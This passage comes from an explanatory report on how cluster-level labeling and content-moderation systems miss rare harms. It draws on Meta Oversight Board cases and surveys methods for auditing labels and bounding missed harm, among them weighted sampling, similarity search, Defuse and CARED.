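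Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98 percent) won. These decisions corrected the removal of individual copies but did not change the label that applied to all the others. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost. Meta's monitoring system had also alerted engineers around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then took it out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals.

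The Board made three recommendations.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Recheck banked content when many users appeal and many of them win | Accepted in part, with changes introduced bank by bank |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked item for review and removing it from the bank if it is acceptable | Accepted in part, and now complete according to Meta |
| Publish the rate of mistaken bank entries for each policy | Declined |

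Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta expected more of its teams to adopt. The breaker pauses enforcement on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks. It thought the rates would be confusing without context, because a later step can correct an early mistake.

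Meta considered the second recommendation complete by March 2026, when it published Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). Meta explains in the report's appendix that a high volume of matches now pauses enforcement on a banked item until someone reviews it. If the review takes longer than the target time, enforcement on that item ends permanently. Meta gave the Board the detailed guidance in confidence, and its public summary doesn't include the target time.

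This rule would probably have ended the removals of the cartoon. But a harmful video that spreads quickly also produces many matches, and if reviewers were late, the system would stop removing it too. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes the system as detecting increases in matches with acceptable content. That would lower this risk, as long as Meta can reliably tell which matches are acceptable.

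### Errors that lead to no appeals

When Meta removes an acceptable post, the user has a reason to appeal, and each appeal tests the label. If a wrong label removes 1,000 posts and each user has a 1 percent chance of appealing, Meta can expect about ten appeals, with only a 0.004 percent chance of receiving none. But if a chatbot's filter lets through 1,000 requests for help spying on a partner, the users have no reason to complain, and their partners don't know about the requests.

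User reports of harmful content on social networks often fail. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerns two AI-generated nude images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Meta had already added the American image to a bank of images to remove, so its system removed a new copy automatically. A user reported the Indian image, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and later closed the user's appeal automatically too. Meta removed the image after the Board selected the case, and banked it only after the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta explained that it had relied on media reports when it banked the American image, and that there were none about the Indian one. Such reports will rarely exist for victims who aren't famous.

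Meta told the Board that its system can close an unreviewed report after 48 hours if its technology doesn't detect a high likelihood of a violation. The only exception was for material showing child sexual abuse. When the technology fails to recognize a type of harm, reports about that harm are also more likely to be closed without review.

A platform can treat the absence of a complaint as evidence that content is acceptable. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* concerns a sexualized video posted in September 2025. Two users reported it, and one appealed, telling the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was real, because she hadn't reported the video herself. The user who appealed said the woman had already closed her account. When Meta's experts finally reviewed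 the video, they restricted it to adults but left it up, and the Board overruled them.

A wrong group label didn't keep the content up in either of these cases. The closest parallel to labeling a harmful cluster harmless would be a mistake in one of Meta's "ignore" banks, which hold acceptable images. One harmful image there could protect all its copies from removal. Nobody would lose a post, so there would be no appeals to trigger the circuit breaker.

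Failing to apply a correct decision widely enough is also a mistake. In *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, a case about a recording of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians, the Oversight Board criticized Meta for not automatically labeling every copy of the same manipulated media.

Nobody appeals a label in a training dataset, so both kinds of error are equally hidden at first. Once a filter trained on those labels is in use, people notice when it blocks an innocent question about phones, but they are much less likely to notice when it lets a spying request through. Meta also describes a company-wide shift from automated detection toward user reports, which may reduce wrongful removals but makes finding harmful content depend more on someone reporting it.

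### What these cases say about frequency

In the cartoon case, one wrong label led to at least 215 removals and remained in force despite 210 decisions against it. We can't tell from this case how often this happens. Meta checked the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it. If one in ten affected users appealed, there were about 2,150 removals; if one in a hundred did, there were about 21,500. The 98 percent success rate for appeals isn't an error rate for the banks either, because it covers only appeals about a single image that Meta later agreed was acceptable.

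In a larger case, Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 items after a bug in its media-matching technology, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. This shows how far an error in such a system can spread. But because the cause was a software fault, the figure is weak evidence of how often reviewers add the wrong image to a matching bank.

The published examples aren't a random sample. Anthropic chose its 2025 case studies because they illustrated emerging trends, and the roleplay and novel clusters stood out because their flag rates were low compared with their concern scores. Unnoticed harm can't appear in case reports, so counting published cases would tend to make wrongful removals look more common, relative to missed harm, than they are.

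Companies could estimate both kinds of error by judging random samples, but Meta has published few such estimates. In *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups*, the Oversight Board found that Meta's data on how it enforces its rules about these symbols weren't detailed enough. The Board has also asked Meta to assess each year how often it misses veiled threats against human rights defenders. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta was still considering whether this was feasible, since recognizing a veiled threat can depend on a region's history and politics.

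## Ways to find and correct the hidden cases

A team can estimate how many harmful examples its cluster labels missed by judging a random sample of the examples labeled harmless. This takes little work, but it finds only the few missed cases in the sample. To find the rest, the team has to look for examples similar to known cases or have every example judged separately, which a language model can do cheaply. Both approaches miss a type of harm that nobody has noticed and the model misclassifies. Some newer methods guarantee a limit on labeling errors, but most limit only the total. Those that limit missed harm need far more human judgments when the harm is rare.

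### Random audits

In the dataset of 100 clusters, majority labels mark 98,000 prompts as harmless, and 980 of these are spying requests. If reviewers judge a random sample of the 98,000, they should find about ten harmful prompts per 1,000. A sample of 1,000 takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds per prompt. Finding ten would give an estimated rate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent, or between 470 and 1,800 missed prompts. If the team also estimates from a second sample that 1,800 of the 2,000 prompts labeled harmful are truly harmful, it can estimate that the labels' recall for harmful prompts is between about 50 and 79 percent.

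A project that kept its individual judgments on ten random seeds per cluster already has such a sample, and can calculate nearly the same interval without further labeling. Central seeds can't be used this way because they aren't a random sample.

An audit measures the loss but repairs little of it, since correcting the ten prompts raises harmful recall only from 64.7 to 65.1 percent. An audit can also miss a rarer harm completely. If only 98 of the 98,000 prompts were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none 37 percent of the time. Reviewers who find nothing in 1,000 prompts can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 0.3 percent, which still allows almost 300 harmful prompts.

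Reviewers' mistakes matter more at such low rates. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of harmless prompts as harmful, the audit finds about 20 apparent cases instead of ten, which doubles the estimate. A second reading of those 20 prompts would take little work and remove most of this error. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a disguised request that reviewers take for harmless looks no different from the other 980 or so prompts they passed.

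### Sampling some clusters more heavily

Reviewers can find more cases by concentrating on clusters they suspect, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose 780 of the 980 spying requests are in 18 clusters about phones, travel and relationships, and reviewers judge 600 prompts from those clusters and 400 from the other 80 clusters. The table shows the expected results.

| | 18 suspected clusters | 80 other clusters | Total |
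|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts labeled harmless | 18,000 | 80,000 | 98,000 |
| Prompts judged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmful prompts found | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| Prompts that each judged prompt represents | 30 | 200 | |
| Estimated harmful prompts | 780 | 200 | 980 |

Without weights, 27 cases in 1,000 would suggest a rate of 2.7 percent, almost three times the true one. The correct estimate of the number of missed cases is

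Σᵢ 1/*π*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the harmful prompts that reviewers found and *π*ᵢ is the chance that prompt *i* had of entering the sample. Candès and colleagues use the same weights when experts check some of a model's labels more often than others.

This sample contains almost three times as many harmful prompts as a uniform one, so the team has more examples to learn from. However, the estimate for the 80 other clusters depends on a single harmful prompt. If reviewers found two there instead of one, the estimated total would rise by 200. The formula also fails if some prompts had no chance of selection, so a team that suspects only certain clusters still has to sample the rest.

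### Withholding labels

A cautious project can leave mixed clusters unlabeled, as Simonson did with most of the posts in the thesis on social media. Suppose it labels a cluster only if the cluster's ten random seeds all have the same label. An everyday cluster has about a 10 percent chance of failing this test, so nine or ten of the 98 would go unlabeled. Those clusters contain about 94 spying requests, and the other 886 requests would still be labeled harmless.

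The same rule withholds the label of a threat cluster about 65 percent of the time, because ten seeds from a cluster that is 90 percent harmful usually include a harmless one. The project would probably lose the labels on at least one of its two threat clusters. A rule based on disagreement mostly catches heavily mixed clusters, and it can miss a cluster that hides a rare harm because such a cluster can look nearly pure.

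### Giving probabilities instead of labels

A soft label gives a prompt a probability of being harmful instead of a yes-or-no label. If the project knew each cluster's true share of harm, every prompt in an everyday cluster would get a probability of 1 percent. Over the 98 clusters these probabilities add up to the correct total of 980. But a question about battery life and a request to read a partner's messages get the same 1 percent, so no cutoff can separate them. A classifier trained on these labels would get its best score by predicting 1 percent for both. The project would also have to estimate each share from only ten seeds per cluster, and the estimate would be zero in nine out of ten everyday clusters.

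Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, estimate a separate probability for each example. They use graph-based propagation, with each human judgment having less effect the farther it travels along the links. The estimate for example *q* is

*p̂*_q = Σⱼ *K*(*q*, *i*ⱼ) *c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *K*(*q*, *i*ⱼ)

where *i*ⱼ is the *j*-th example that someone judged, *c*ⱼ is the label that person chose, and *K* measures how strongly the links connect two examples. The denominator indicates how much evidence has reached *q*. Klees and colleagues use it to calculate a confidence interval, which is wide where few people have judged anything nearby.

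They also prove a guarantee that covers every example instead of the average. With enough judgments, the chance that even one estimate is off by more than a chosen amount stays below a chosen limit. This would protect rare cases, but the proof relies on the smoothness assumption, which a harmful "her phone" prompt right beside a harmless "my phone" prompt violates. The required number of judgments is also large, on the order of

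*n*^{1 − 1/(2(*d* + 1))} log *n*

for *n* examples with embeddings of *d* numbers. Klees and colleagues use 20 numbers in their experiments. For a million examples, that comes to about 720,000 judgments even before counting the constant and the logarithm.

In practice the method needs far fewer. One test used 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people, so the researchers could compare their estimates with how those people's labels were split. With one judgment for every ten photographs, the typical error was 0.109, slightly lower than the 0.110 and 0.113 of two simpler ways of averaging nearby labels. These scores cover whole datasets, and the main results don't report rare classes separately. Klees and colleagues note that where one class dominates, as in a group of phone questions that includes a spying request, estimates can be overconfident until people have judged some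 examples of the less common classes.

### Confidence intervals for groups

Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, calculate how wrong the combined votes of labeling functions could be. They estimate each function's overall error rate from 100 labeled examples. Then, for any group of examples, they find the lowest and highest share of harmful ones consistent with those error rates and the observed votes. They don't assume the functions make independent errors, and the intervals hold for all groups at once.

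This avoids the false confidence in the earlier example of three labeling functions, where the label model gave a 99.96 percent probability that certain spying requests were harmless. All three functions vote harmless on about 1,460 of the 2,000 requests. If all of these were harmful, they would account for only 1.5 percentage points of each function's 6.7 percent error rate, so the interval for that group runs from 0 to 100 percent harmful. But any other group of 1,460 prompts with three harmless votes gets the same interval, so reviewers can't use the intervals to find the spying requests.

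Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are not tight for small groups or few functions. They tested the method on eight datasets, including images of animals, film reviews and text messages. On the text messages, their combined labels were wrong 8 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Snorkel. The scores again average over all examples, so they don't measure how well the method handles a rare class.

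### Searching outward from known cases

Once reviewers have found a harmful example, a program can retrieve the examples most similar to it (its nearest neighbors) for them to judge. Any new harmful examples they find become starting points for the next round.

Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, tested a version of this on three image collections, the largest with 10 billion images. Earlier methods scored every unlabeled image before choosing which ones people should label. Coleman and colleagues considered only the nearest neighbors of images that people had already labeled. They found similar shares of the rare concepts and cut the computation needed for selection by up to a factor of 1,000. This makes the search practical for very large datasets, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels people must provide.

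How many harmful examples the search finds depends on how close together they lie in the embedding. Suppose each cluster contains ten spying requests, and an audit has found ten in total, most of them in different clusters. Reviewers then judge the 50 nearest neighbors of each one found, or 500 prompts. If the requests in each cluster lie close together, the reviewers find about 86 more, or one for every six judgments. If the requests are scattered among ordinary questions, the neighbors are no more likely to be harmful than other prompts, and the reviewers find about five.

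Even in the good case, the team would have found only about 96 of the 980 requests. To find the others, the search has to match requests on different subjects, such as reading a partner's messages and finding out which hotel the partner is staying in. The question-based embeddings of Peng and colleagues might allow this, and the team could use the ten cases from the audit to decide which question to ask.

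The search can't start without a first example. Clusters can help people find one, as the Shuttle experiment showed, and so can user reports or accounts of misuse elsewhere. A team can also write an example itself, but only of a harm it has already thought of. Cases found by searching can't replace a random audit, because nobody knows how likely each prompt was to turn up.

### Looking for groups of errors

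Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar examples on which a classifier does badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups examples by their embedding, correct label and predicted label together, so that a group tends to share both a subject and a type of mistake. It then suggests a short description of each group. Because Domino compares predictions with labels, it needs labels that don't share the classifier's errors. If a classifier had learned to copy the cluster labels and a team tested it against those same labels, Domino would find no errors on spying requests.

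Instead of relying on errors in existing data, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, generate new ones, in four steps:

1. A generative model encodes each training image as a short list of numbers, changes the numbers slightly, and produces a slightly different image from them.
2. The method keeps the new images for which the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label. It clusters these suspected errors.
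3. People label ten images from each cluster. If more than half of those labels contradict the classifier, the cluster counts as a "misclassification region".
4. Every image generated from that region gets the majority label, and the classifier trains on them.

This repaired many errors in three image classifiers. Accuracy on the regions rose from 29.1 to 96.4 percent for handwritten digits, from 31.2 to 99.9 percent for house numbers, and from 27.8 to 85.6 percent for traffic signs. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by a point or less. However, the method assigns one label to all the images from a region, including the 256 on which Slack and colleagues tested the result. The test would therefore miss any image that differed from the majority of its region. Slack and colleagues reduced this risk by generating only images close to the center of each region, so that all the images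 from a region appeared to belong to one class.

The rule in the third step can discard a minority failure mode, just as majority labeling does. If the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of a cluster, the chance that at least six of the ten images contradict it is about 5 percent. If it is wrong on 10 percent, the chance is about one in 7,000. The clusters contain only suspected errors, so a real failure should make up a larger share of them than of ordinary data, which reduces this risk. A team could set the threshold below one half, or treat a single contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

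Spying requests would probably never reach that step if the training labels came from clusters. The classifier would classify the requests as harmless, which would match the training labels, so Defuse would not detect an error. Shin and colleagues' slice search has a similar limit, since it relies on labeling functions disagreeing with the combined label.

### Labeling every example with a language model

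Cluster-level labeling reduces the number of human judgments needed, but a language model can label every example individually without any human judgments. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025) estimate that labeling 100,000 short reviews with OpenAI's o1, an expensive model at the time, would cost about $1,656. That assumes 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of input and 20 of output per review, and excludes the tokens o1 uses to reason before answering. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of individually summarizing 100,000 conversations for Clio, with a cheaper model, at $45.

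Judging ten seeds in each of 100 clusters takes a person about eight hours, so at this scale propagation saves little or nothing compared with a cheap model. At the same prices, labeling 100 million prompts with a model would cost between $45,000 and $1.7 million. Propagation would still need only 1,000 human judgments if 100 clusters were enough, though a dataset that large would probably need more clusters. Propagation therefore makes the most financial sense for very large datasets, or where only a human expert can label reliably.

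Individual labels also remove the main cause of the hidden cases, because a prompt's label no longer depends on its neighbors. The model can improve on cluster labels even if it misses most of the spying requests. If it catches 95 percent of the 1,800 threats in the threat clusters, or 1,710, it needs to catch only 90 of the 980 spying requests, about 9 percent, to match the recall of majority labels on harmful prompts. Catching 60 percent of the spying requests would raise that recall from 64.7 to 82.7 percent.

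The drawback is more false alarms. If the model also flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts, it would produce about 970 false alarms, and precision would be 70 percent instead of 90. People could remove most of these by judging the roughly 3,300 flagged prompts individually, which would take about 27 hours.

There is some direct evidence that a model can do better than propagation when human judgments are very scarce. Klees and colleagues tried CLIP, an image model, on six datasets without giving it any human judgments from them. When only one image in 100 had a human judgment, CLIP gave the best estimates on three of the six. With ten times as many judgments, propagation did better on most of the datasets.

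### Errors that models share

Even when a language model labels each example separately, it can misread a whole group of similar examples in the same way, as Thapaliya and colleagues found with academic papers. For example, it might regularly mistake polite requests to monitor a partner for concern about safety and mislabel them. Current models are stronger and would probably recognize most spying requests, but a team can't know which types its model misreads without checking some of the labels.

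Methods that reduce the cost of model labels can make such errors harder to notice. Lu and colleagues use three small specialized models to vote on each text, and send it to a language model only if the three disagree too much. After every 2,000 difficult texts, the small models train on the language model's answers. This cost 74 percent less than labeling everything with GPT-3.5 Turbo and was about six points more accurate. On three toxicity datasets, average accuracy was 77.6 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the best small model alone. But if all three small models label a spying request harmless, the method doesn't send it to the language model.

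Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation*, choose language models separately for each example. They predict each model's accuracy from the example's embedding, then query the cheapest set whose vote should be reliable enough. On a general knowledge test, this cost about 40 percent less than querying every model and was more accurate. On film reviews, it halved the cost and lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percent.

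The reliability of a vote is calculated on the assumption that the models make independent errors. Under that assumption, the majority vote of three models that are each right 90 percent of the time is right 97 percent of the time. If the models all make the same errors, the vote is right only 90 percent of the time.

Elumar and colleagues also have no correct labels, so they update each model's estimated accuracy according to how often it agrees with the vote. If two of three models misread a certain kind of spying request and the third recognizes it, the third model's estimated accuracy falls each time it is right. Because the estimates depend on the embedding, the drop is largest on similar requests, where that model's vote is needed. A random human audit would reveal the problem if these requests were common enough to appear in the sample.

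### Guarantees on total error

Several methods combine model labels with human checks and guarantee a limit on errors. One of them, by Candès and colleagues, accepts a model's most confident labels and sends the rest to experts. They tested it on three text tasks with a limit of 5 percent wrong labels.

| Task | Wrong labels from GPT-4o alone | Share that experts still labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text contains misinformation | 18.6% | 82% |
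| Whether a headline treats global warming as a serious concern | 24.8% | 72% |
| Political bias of a news article | 37.7% | 86% |

The savings were modest because GPT-4o made many errors and its confidence estimates were poor. A more accurate model would save more. Correcting GPT-4o's confidence estimates separately for five clusters of news sources reduced the share of the last task left to experts from 86 to 83 percent. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, using a newly trained confidence estimate, reduced that share to 58 percent.

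*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes this as a "dataset-level accuracy guarantee", so a rare harm can still go entirely unlabeled. Another method, Conformal Labeling, limits the share of wrong labels among those it accepts from the model. A 5 percent limit wouldn't protect a rare harm either. In the dataset of 100 clusters, the method could accept a harmless label for every prompt, and only 2.78 percent of those labels would be wrong.

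*ScaleDoc* (2025) also aims to meet an overall accuracy target. A lightweight model filters most documents, and a language model processes only the ambiguous ones. If the lightweight model confidently classifies a rare harmful document as harmless, the document doesn't reach the language model.

### Guarantees on missed harm

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) instead lets the user set a target for recall, the share of all positive records that the method finds. A cheap model scores every record, and a more expensive source of labels, called the oracle, labels a sample. The method uses that sample to choose a cutoff score so that, with high probability, the records above it meet the recall target.

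Applying this idea takes more judgments when harms are rarer. In a simple version, a team judges random prompts until it has found 29 harmful ones, then sets the cutoff at the lowest score among them. The chance that more than 10 percent of all harmful prompts fall below that cutoff is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. Finding 29 harmful prompts takes about 1,040 judgments at the dataset's prevalence of 2.78 percent, and about 29,000 at a prevalence of one in a thousand.

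The guarantee holds even if the scoring model is poor, but the result may then be useless. If the model gives spying requests the same scores as everyday questions, the cutoff has to be so low that nearly every prompt is above it. Recall is also measured against the oracle's labels, so if the oracle is a language model that misreads a type of harm, the examples it misreads don't count as misses.

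*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) introduces CARED, a method that limits errors within each true class. It was developed for labeling cell types in batches of tissue images, where a rare type can be medically important. For each cell, CARED lists every type whose score from an image model passes that type's own cutoff. If the list has at most one type, CARED labels the cell automatically. Otherwise, an expert chooses from the list later.

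Experts also review a random share of each batch, 10 percent in the main experiments, whatever the model predicted. If the lists omit the correct type too often for cells of type *k*, CARED loosens the cutoff for that type. The update is

*α*_{k,t+1} = *α*_{k,t} + *γ*ₖ Σ (*α* − err)

where the sum runs over the reviewed cells of type *k* in batch *t*, *α* is the error limit, err is 1 if the list omitted the correct type and 0 otherwise, *α*_{k,t} sets the current cutoff, and *γ*ₖ is the size of the adjustment. A lower *α*_{k,t} puts type *k* on more lists, so CARED labels fewer cells automatically. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at most a share *α* of the unreviewed cells of each type get a wrong automatic label. The proof depends on the random review and doesn't require later batches to resemble earlier ones.

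CARED was tested on more than 300,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, with labels based on gene activity standing in for experts' answers. With a limit of 10 percent, the total share of wrong automatic labels stayed below it, and up to 70 percent of cells needed no expert.

If the labels were harmful and harmless, this guarantee would cover harmful recall. In the long run, CARED would automatically label no more than 10 percent of the unreviewed harmful prompts as harmless. Spying requests make up 35 percent of the harmful prompts in the example dataset, so CARED couldn't mislabel all of them and stay within the limit. It could still mislabel every prompt of a type that made up less than 10 percent. The team could prevent this by giving that type its own label, but only after someone had identified it.

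Even if CARED cut expert labeling by 70 percent, experts would still have to judge about 30,000 of 100,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 seeds for cluster-level labeling. The reduction would be smaller if the model couldn't tell spying requests from everyday questions, because CARED would then list both labels for most everyday prompts and leave those prompts to experts.

The guarantee also takes time to become useful for a rare class, because CARED adjusts the cutoff only when an expert reviews a member of that class. The rarest cell type in the pancreas images made up 2 percent of the cells, so a 10 percent review would include about 200 of them. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, reviewing 10,000 of 100,000 prompts would turn up only about ten harmful ones to use in setting the cutoff.
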